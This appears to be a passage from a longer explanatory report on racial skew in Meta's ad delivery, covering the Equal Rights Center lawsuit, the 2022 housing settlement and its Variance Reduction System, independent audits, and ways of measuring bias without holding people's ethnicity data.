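On 11 February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, sued Meta in the D.C. Superior Court, the city's trial court. The Center tests businesses for discrimination, for example by checking whether taxis stop for Black passengers. It has a staff of 16, according to its director, Scott (2025), in *ERC v. Meta is "the most important tech case"*. Three legal organisations represent it.

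Washington's consumer protection law allows a public interest organisation to sue on behalf of consumers who could bring the case themselves, if the organisation has a close enough connection to their interests. The Center sued on behalf of Black Facebook and Instagram users in the city. It alleges that Meta's delivery software disproportionately shows for-profit colleges' adverts to Black users and public colleges' adverts to white users.

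The Center makes two claims. The first is that Meta denies Black users equal service, which would break the Human Rights Act and therefore the consumer law too. The Center doesn't have to prove that Meta intended to discriminate, because the act also covers neutral practices with a discriminatory effect. The second claim is that Meta deceives users by saying it picks the most relevant and valuable adverts for them, when it picks them partly by race.

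| What Maya lacks | What the Equal Rights Center used |
|---|---|
| A reason to suspect Meta | The 2024 audit |
| The inference about her | Nothing, because its claims concern who received the adverts, not what Meta's records say |
| Proof of the cause | Pairs of similar adverts, run at the same time for the same audience |
| A comparison with white users | The white voters in the audit's audience |
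| A claim large enough to pursue | A claim for a whole group, including an order to change the system |

The Center still relied on other people's work. Without the researchers' audit, it would have had little direct evidence about college adverts.

### What the court decided

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused Meta's request to dismiss the case. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) goes through Meta's arguments.

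Meta argued that the Center had not identified anyone who could have sued. It said there were "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in Washington, if any, had received the adverts, let alone attended a for-profit college and been worse off as a result. The same gap in the evidence would stop Maya. The judge held that naming the group was enough for the Center to bring the case, and that Meta's point was relevant to whether the Center would win.

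Meta also asked the judge to apply a narrower rule about adverts that say a business will refuse certain people. She replied that the Center was complaining about where Meta sent the adverts, not what they said, and called the allegation of unequal service "archetypal". Meta then argued that the Center had shown neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified effect on Black users. She held that the Center had done enough on the effect by linking a specific practice, the use of the delivery software, to a specific disparity. She also found that the Center had identified the statements it objected to as deceptive, and didn't have to prove they had misled anyone.

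Meta's last argument relied on Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services. The judge held that Section 230 protects Meta only from claims about harm from content that other people provide. The colleges wrote the adverts, but the alleged harm came from Meta steering the adverts by race. It made no difference that Meta would have had nothing to steer without them.

### What it did not decide

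At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A case can go ahead even if success looks "very remote and unlikely", according to an earlier decision quoted in the order. Judge Williams therefore did not find that Meta discriminates.

The Center's evidence also has a gap. The audit drew its audiences from voter records in other states, such as Florida and North Carolina, so nobody has shown how Meta delivers college adverts in Washington. Meta presumably runs the same software there, but the size of any skew could differ. If its case survives, the Center may be able to fill this gap by demanding Meta's internal records, which Maya could not get with an access request.

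The judge did not consider whether relevance could justify the skew. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, argues that it can't. He led the legal team that developed the case, so he is not neutral. He cites *Henderson v. United States* (1950), about a railway that reserved only a few dining-car tables for Black passengers. The railway argued that few Black passengers wanted to eat there, but the Supreme Court held that low average demand did not justify refusing a passenger a meal. Brody argues that Meta likewise can't justify showing a Black user fewer adverts for public colleges on the grounds that other Black users click on them less.

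The comparison works if receiving adverts is a service Meta owes its users equally. The Center says it is, because adverts tell people about opportunities they might never have found, and users give Meta their data in return. Meta could reply that a passenger without a table goes hungry, while a student who doesn't see an advert can look up the college. Much of the case may depend on which argument a court finds more convincing.

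### Where the case stands

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing. It reports no decision on whether Meta broke the law, and neither does *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the Center.

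Two legal disputes elsewhere could affect it, one of them over Section 230. Massachusetts's highest court has allowed a case about Instagram's design to proceed, but courts disagree about whether the law protects a platform's algorithms, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. The D.C. Court of Appeals, Washington's highest local court, had not settled the point when Judge Williams ruled. EPIC, a US privacy organisation that welcomed the decision, says companies that lose this argument early in federal court can't appeal at once to delay handing over evidence. Washington's local courts don't have to follow it.

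The other dispute is about who may sue. In June 2026 Meta asked the same trial court to dismiss a consumer group's case about scam adverts. It argued that Facebook users have agreed to sue only in California, so an organisation can't sue in Washington on their behalf. Other judges of the court had dismissed similar cases against Hilton, Hyatt and the car rental firm Avis. The group suing Hilton and Avis appealed, and the D.C. Courts' *February 2026 Regular Calendar* (2026) listed both appeals for 17 February. They were still undecided when Meta filed.

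The city's government disagrees. The District of Columbia (2026) argued in a brief that March that an arbitration agreement can't defeat an organisation's claim if the organisation never signed it, and that the consumers don't have to be able to sue in the same place. The city relies on such organisations to help enforce its consumer law.

If the appeals court agrees with Hilton and Avis, Meta could use the ruling to challenge the Equal Rights Center's right to sue, because Washington's courts must consider whether a plaintiff has that right. The clause in Maya's terms of service would then block both Maya and the organisation suing on her behalf.

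### One request to every data broker

California has made one step much easier for its residents, which is asking data brokers to delete their data. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, they can send a single request to every registered broker through an official website that opened in January 2026. They prove that they live in California and enter details such as their name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. Separate requests to the 575 or so registered brokers would take about 96 hours, at ten minutes each.

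Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the list of requests at least every 45 days and delete matching records, including inferences based on them. They must also keep deleting new data about the same people. Brokers that fail to delete can be fined $200 per request per day, so one that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Independent audits begin in 2028.

The website also lets people avoid some brokers' difficult opt-out processes. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports a settlement with an Iowa company that had allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. But unregistered brokers don't receive requests made through the website, and a broker may fail to find someone whose record has an old email address.

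A request leaves a lot of data in place. Brokers can keep information from public records, such as voter registrations, and some data that other laws cover, such as credit reports. The request doesn't apply to companies that people deal with directly, so if Maya moved to California and used the website, Meta would keep its own records of her likes, friends and groups. The request also doesn't change models that brokers have already trained, so a model trained on millions of people's records could still estimate Maya's ethnicity the next time someone supplied her name and address.

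Deleting data can also make a complaint harder. A broker that has erased Maya's record can no longer send her a copy, so she would need to request one from each company before asking it to delete her data.

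## Can bias be checked without guessing people's ethnicity?

Somebody has to know or estimate people's ethnicity to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. That need not be the company that runs the system, and nobody needs to keep a permanent list of who belongs to which group. But few companies hold any information on ethnicity. Meta keeps neither stated nor inferred ethnicity in its user database, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, a consultancy that checks Meta's housing adverts for bias. Many users would probably want it to stay that way, but they may also want proof that Meta doesn't show them worse jobs and homes than it shows other people, and it is hard to give them both.

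### Why ignoring ethnicity is not enough

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a system is fair if it doesn't use the protected characteristic. A hypothetical lender shows why this fails. It receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B, and all the applicants have the same income and bill-payment record. Without asking about ethnicity, it approves everyone in the north of the city and refuses everyone in the south, where it lost money years ago. If more of group B's applicants live in the south, the lender will refuse group B more often.

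| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north (approved) | 800 | 200 |
| Live in the south (refused) | 200 | 800 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

The lender's records show 2,000 applications, half of them approved. Even an honest manager could not tell from them that one group is approved four times as often as the other. Dropping the postcode would remove this lender's bias, because the postcode is the only fact it uses about each applicant. A platform that uses thousands of likes and clicks can't fix the problem by dropping one column. Facebook's Special Ad audiences were skewed in much the same way as the lookalike audiences they replaced.

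Unawareness still has some value because it stops staff and software from using ethnicity directly, and a company that holds no ethnicity data can't leak or sell it. But without that data, the company can't tell whether its system is fair.

### The 2022 settlement

On 21 June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts and filed an agreed settlement the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the case as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to the options that let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits, to the lookalike tool, and to the software that decides who in the chosen audience sees an advert. Meta denied wrongdoing.

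Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. The sum was trivial for Meta, and the other terms mattered far more. Meta had to stop using Special Ad audiences for housing adverts and build the Variance Reduction System, which makes the people who see a housing advert more like the audience the advertiser chose.

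Meta launched the system in the United States in January 2023. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company could not wait for the industry to agree on an approach. Meta extended the system to US job and credit adverts that October, although the settlement did not require it.

### How the system works

Meta needs each viewer's ethnicity to measure the gap between the two audiences, so it guesses it with BISG, the surname-and-address method. It puts each person in the group with the highest BISG probability, provided that probability is at least 50%. It then adds random noise to the totals for each group, so that nobody can work back from a total to an individual, and it does not save the guesses.

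The system works out two sets of shares for every advert. The eligible shares describe the people whom the advertiser's settings allow to see it. Meta samples these people, aiming for 6,000, and gives each one a weight equal to the number of adverts of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. Someone who saw 3,000 adverts therefore counts ten times as much as someone who saw 300. The delivered shares describe who has received the advert so far. They count impressions, meaning the number of times the advert appeared on a screen. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs:

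variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share − delivered share |

Here is an invented advert for a flat:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| White | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 30, so the variance is 15%. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each shifted impression twice, once as one group's gain and once as another's loss. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 15 of every 100 impressions from African American to White users. The settlement's main limit is 10%, so this advert fails. It would also fail if White users had received too many impressions by the same margin.

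The system narrows the gap by changing the advertiser's bid in the auctions that decide who sees the advert. In the invented auction described earlier, a job advert was worth 2.7 cents in group A and 2.3 cents in group B, so 700 people in group A saw it and 300 in group B. If Meta raised the $2 bid by 22% for people in group B, the advert would be worth 2.7 cents there too.

Meta's system can't apply a rule as simple as that, because the software that adjusts bids does not receive anyone's ethnicity. Imana and colleagues explain that it gets the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person about to see an advert. It has learned from past data whether raising or lowering the bid for such a person tends to shrink the gap. This can only work if the embedding carries clues to ethnicity, so the system in effect uses proxies for ethnicity to reduce a skew that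 other proxies caused.

The advertiser's choices also determine how balanced the eligible audience is. If those choices produced an audience that was 95% White, the system would treat a set of viewers that was 95% White as a perfect match. For housing adverts, Meta limits this problem by withdrawing targeting options such as age, gender and postcode.

### What the official reviewer checks

Meta does not have to keep every advert under the limit. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for the share of housing adverts that had to meet it, which rose in stages during that year. The settlement also required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the department's consent. Its report for May to August 2024 found that Meta had passed every target. These are the figures for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions:

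| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% of adverts | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |

So about one in seven of these adverts was still outside the 10% limit for race, and Meta was complying with the settlement.

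Guidehouse calculated the variances itself and got exactly the same percentages as Meta, but this confirms only the arithmetic, because Meta had supplied the number of impressions for each group. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data for 10 million users and 10,000 adverts, and found that the results were sensitive to the BISG cut-off. It accepted a 50% cut-off as reasonable because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it, though common use does not show that it is accurate.

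Errors in BISG carry over into Meta's counts of who sees an advert. Suppose a Black woman called Smith lives in a mostly White suburb and BISG classes her as White. When she sees an advert for a flat, Meta counts one more White viewer. In the North Carolina test, BISG misclassified Black voters far more often than White ones, and Meta's publications don't make clear whether its system allows for such errors.

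### What an independent test found

In June 2025 Imana and colleagues published the first test of the system done without Meta's help. They ran two copies of each advert and declared only one as a housing advert, which switched the system on for that copy. The adverts were for other things, such as a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance, because leaving a real housing advert undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20, to an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter register, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women.

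The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. For gender, the variance was mostly under 5% even with the system off.

The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those adverts are bound to lie near their own average, which makes the system look good almost automatically. But independent evidence supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the White voters on the researchers' lists to real accounts, which left an audience that was about 43% Black and 57% White, close to the 42% and 58% average they used. The finding therefore seems sound.

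With the system on, an advert reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same money, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The researchers showed each copy to a different set of people so that the two wouldn't compete with each other, which means some of the difference in any one pair could be due to competition from other advertisers. They repeated each test on three audiences to reduce this problem.

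The researchers also declared the hair-product advert as a job advert and as a credit advert. With the system off, Black users received 60–65% of the impressions. Declaring the advert as housing reduced this to 43–44%, but declaring it as a job or credit advert reduced it only to 55–60%. Meta had chosen to extend the system to jobs and credit and set its own standard for them, which appears to be much looser than the one for housing. This result comes from one advert, but the difference appeared in all three repetitions.

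### What the terms allow

One weakness of the settlement is that it counts impressions rather than people. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by gender can be zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen it.

Another weakness of the check is that it counts adverts regardless of their size. Meta may leave 19% of larger housing adverts outside the 10% limit for race, and an advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter from 32,867 US political adverts that ran in 2024, for which Meta publishes figures. If Meta left out the largest 19% of them, 79% of all impressions would fall outside the limit, compared with about 19% if it left out adverts at random. They had no evidence that Meta chooses adverts this way, but the reviewer has not been asked to check.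 Housing adverts may also vary less in size than political ones.

The settlement also allows levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. In the auction example, Meta could cut the bid for group A by 18% instead of raising it for group B. Then 300 people in each group would see the advert, instead of 700 in group A and 300 in group B. The variance would be zero, but group B would gain nothing. Something like this happened in the researchers' tests of the hair-product advert. In four of the six comparisons, by race or by gender, the advert reached fewer people in both groups when the system was on.

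Fairness doesn't have to cause these losses. Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Splitting the budget doesn't guarantee that equal numbers are reached, and ordinary advertisers couldn't do it because they don't know who belongs to which group. Meta could do it for them, but it would still have to guess which group each person belongs to.

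Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, turned these findings into minimum standards for the legal organisation Upturn. She wants such systems to count people reached, cover large campaigns as well as small ones, and forbid levelling down. She also wants them to extend to insurance, education and health care, and to characteristics such as disability and national origin. Adding these characteristics makes the dilemma worse. BISG can estimate race from a surname and an address, but nothing comparable exists for disability, so a platform would have to ask people about it or infer it from their behaviour.

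### After June 2026

The settlement lasted four years, and court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, as of November 2025 neither side had filed anything with the court since January 2023, so neither had asked for an extension. The Justice Department lists the reviewer's reports only up to December 2024. Austin's post on Meta's website was still online in July 2026 and was last updated in December 2023.

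These records don't show whether Meta kept the system running after the deadline. Unless the two sides agreed to an extension, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or to pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its adverts, but the federal government has been giving up disparate impact cases and seems unlikely to seek a similar settlement. Meta may well keep the system, since it has already built it and dropping it would attract lawsuits. The test of job adverts suggests that Meta would apply a weaker version if left to itself.

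### When the guess distorts the answer

A regulator who wants to check the invented lender for bias has the same problem as Meta, because the lender holds no ethnicity data. Suppose she estimates ethnicity from postcodes. She knows that 80% of people in the north belong to group A and 80% of people in the south belong to group B.

If she uses a cut-off of 50%, as Meta does, she will put all 1,000 northerners in group A and all 1,000 southerners in group B. She will then find that the lender approves 100% of group A and none of group B, and will report a gap of 100 percentage points when the true gap is 60.

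She can get a more accurate estimate by keeping the probabilities. Each northerner counts as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 in group B, and each southerner the other way round. Each group then has 1,000 expected members, of whom 800 have loans in group A and 200 in group B, which gives the correct gap of 60 points.

But it works only if ethnicity makes no difference within a postcode. Suppose the loan officers also favour group A when they meet applicants. In the north they approve 95% of group A and 60% of group B, and in the south 40% and 5%.

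| Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | True | With a cut-off | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender looks only at the postcode | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Loan officers also favour group A | 68 | 76 | 46 |

The probabilities now hide a third of the gap, because they can't distinguish between two neighbours whom the officers treat differently.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed both methods and tested them on US mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. They found that assigning people a race by a probability cut-off generally exaggerates a disparity, by an amount that depends heavily on the cut-off chosen, while using the probabilities directly tends to understate it. An agency that uses probabilities, such as the CFPB, is therefore more likely to miss discrimination than to find it where there is none.

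Advert audits are different because the auditor sees only totals, not who received the advert. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what happens when an auditor has no voter register that records race and must guess people's ethnicity to build the audience. In an invented example, an auditor buys 1,000 names labelled Black and 1,000 labelled White, and 80% of the labels on each list are correct. She runs two adverts, and each reaches 1,000 people. Black people actually make up 56% of the first advert's viewers and 50% of the second's, a gap of 6 percentage points.

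She sees only the labels, not the viewers' actual ethnicity. Of the 560 Black viewers of the first advert, 448 are labelled correctly, and 88 of the 440 White viewers are wrongly labelled Black. She counts 536 Black viewers, or 53.6%. For the second advert the errors cancel out and she gets 50%, so she measures a gap of 3.6 points. With the test used in the college audit, the true 6-point gap would score 2.7, well over the threshold of 1.64. Hers scores 1.61, so she reports no significant skew.

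The simplest remedy is to scale the measured gap back up. If the lists are right 80% of the time, every gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, so dividing the measured 3.6 points by 0.6 gives the true 6. Imana and colleagues developed a fuller correction that uses the guessing method's error rates, and in their simulations it detected skews that the uncorrected test had missed. They needed simulated adverts because nobody knows the true skew of a real one.

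Such a correction could allow audits outside the few US states that record race on the voter register. In Britain, an auditor could build audiences with the Ethnicity Estimator, which guesses ethnicity from names, and correct for its mistakes, if she also removed the effect of region. The result would depend on whether the error rate was right for Facebook users. For Black Caribbean people, many of whom have common British surnames, the guesses might be too poor to be worth correcting.

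Even uncorrected guesses can be useful. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which using estimates of race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the disparities, but could still help show which group was worse off.

### Asking people, and hiding their answers

Companies can ask people their ethnicity instead of guessing it, and Meta and LinkedIn have both invited users to state theirs for fairness checks. People's own answers avoid the errors of BISG and let them describe themselves as they wish. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. If people who have had the worst experiences with a company are the least willing to answer, a test based on volunteers will make the company look fairer than it is. Outside auditors have also tried recruiting volunteers, though voter registers have proved cheaper.

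Some questions about bias depend on the race a person appears to be, rather than the race they would report. Airbnb, the home-rental company, has people judge guests' apparent race from their names and photos. A host who discriminates by race acts on what they see, so perceived race is the right thing to measure.

A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, could check for bias without the company learning anyone's ethnicity. It would hold people's ethnicity, receive a list of who got which advert, and return only totals. Audits based on voter registers already come close to this, since Meta isn't told anyone's race and the researchers never learn which individuals saw the advert. A permanent body would be more powerful, but it would hold both a register of ethnicity and a record of what each person did online, so the arrangement would depend on that body being trustworthy.

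Cryptography can reduce the need to trust any one organisation with people's ethnicity. Suppose Ann and Carla belong to an ethnic group and Ben doesn't. Each person's phone records membership as 1 or 0 and splits it into two random numbers that add up to it. Ann's 1 becomes 7 and −6, Ben's 0 becomes 3 and −3, and Carla's 1 becomes −4 and 5. The platform receives the first number of each pair, and an outside body receives the second. When all three people have seen an advert, the platform's numbers add up to 6 and the outside body's to −4. The two totals add up to 2, the number of group members who saw the advert. Neither organisation can work out anyone's answer unless they share the individual numbers with each other.

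People can also hide their answers from everyone with a coin. Each person tosses one in private and answers truthfully if it comes up heads. If it comes up tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. No single "yes" proves anything, since a quarter of all people will say it by chance. But if 35% of the eligible audience say "yes" and only 31% of those who saw the job advert, the group's true shares are 20% and 12%:

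true share = 2 × (share saying "yes" − 25%)

Because of the noise, the test needs several times as many people to detect the same gap. Meta's own noise has a similar effect, and Imana and colleagues complain that the company hasn't disclosed how much it adds. An outsider who finds a skew can't rule out that the noise produced it. Imana and colleagues also doubt that the noise does much to protect privacy, because BISG is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same guess.

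These techniques protect the answers people give, but they don't persuade anyone to answer. They also can't correct wrong answers.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The GDPR also requires European companies to get explicit consent before they process data on ethnicity. But Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

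The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for placing targeted job adverts and for judging whether people are creditworthy. It doesn't include housing adverts, the subject of Meta's American settlement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to AI systems that are not high-risk.

Even with this permission, a company that has no ethnicity data still has to get some. The rule against sharing the data with other parties protects users but makes it hard for an independent researcher to repeat the company's test. The Act also doesn't entitle the people affected to see the results.

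### The case for not having the data

Some people think that nobody should compile data on ethnicity, even for a good purpose. The most serious argument is that others may later use the data in ways its collectors never intended. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and after the German invasion in 1940 the occupiers used them to find Jews. In 1942 the US Census Bureau provided neighbourhood figures that the army used when it removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. France, partly because of its own wartime history, sharply restricts the recording of ethnic origin, and its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on it.

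Mobilewalla's report on protesters shows that a company will estimate people's race for a customer when nothing stops it. A company allowed to estimate ethnicity for fairness checks could use the same system for other purposes, and its users would find it hard to tell when it did.

Benthall and Haynes object to the racial categories themselves, arguing that sorting people by race to make a system fairer can entrench the sorting. They suggest that software instead look for patterns of segregation in the data, such as groups of people who live and socialise separately, and correct for those. This would avoid racial labels, but the groups the software finds may not match any that the law protects, and a court would want to know whether they do.

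The strongest reply is that withholding data on ethnicity no longer prevents anyone from guessing it. Gemini classified voters in Lebanon by religious sect from their names alone, and a language model can guess who in France has Algerian parents without French census data. Where official figures don't exist, companies can still profile people, but anyone checking for discrimination struggles to prove it. The argument about the registers still holds for permanent records with names attached, but it is much weaker against temporary estimates that exist only as totals, which is roughly what Meta's system produces.

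Critics of such data could instead support changing the system without measuring its bias. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for adverts about homes, jobs and credit, and Ebadolahi wants platforms to ask people which opportunities interest them. Neither requires knowing anyone's ethnicity. Both would remove much of the skew that comes from predicting clicks, but not the skew that arises when other advertisers pay more to reach one group. A platform would need data on ethnicity to find out how much of that skew remained.
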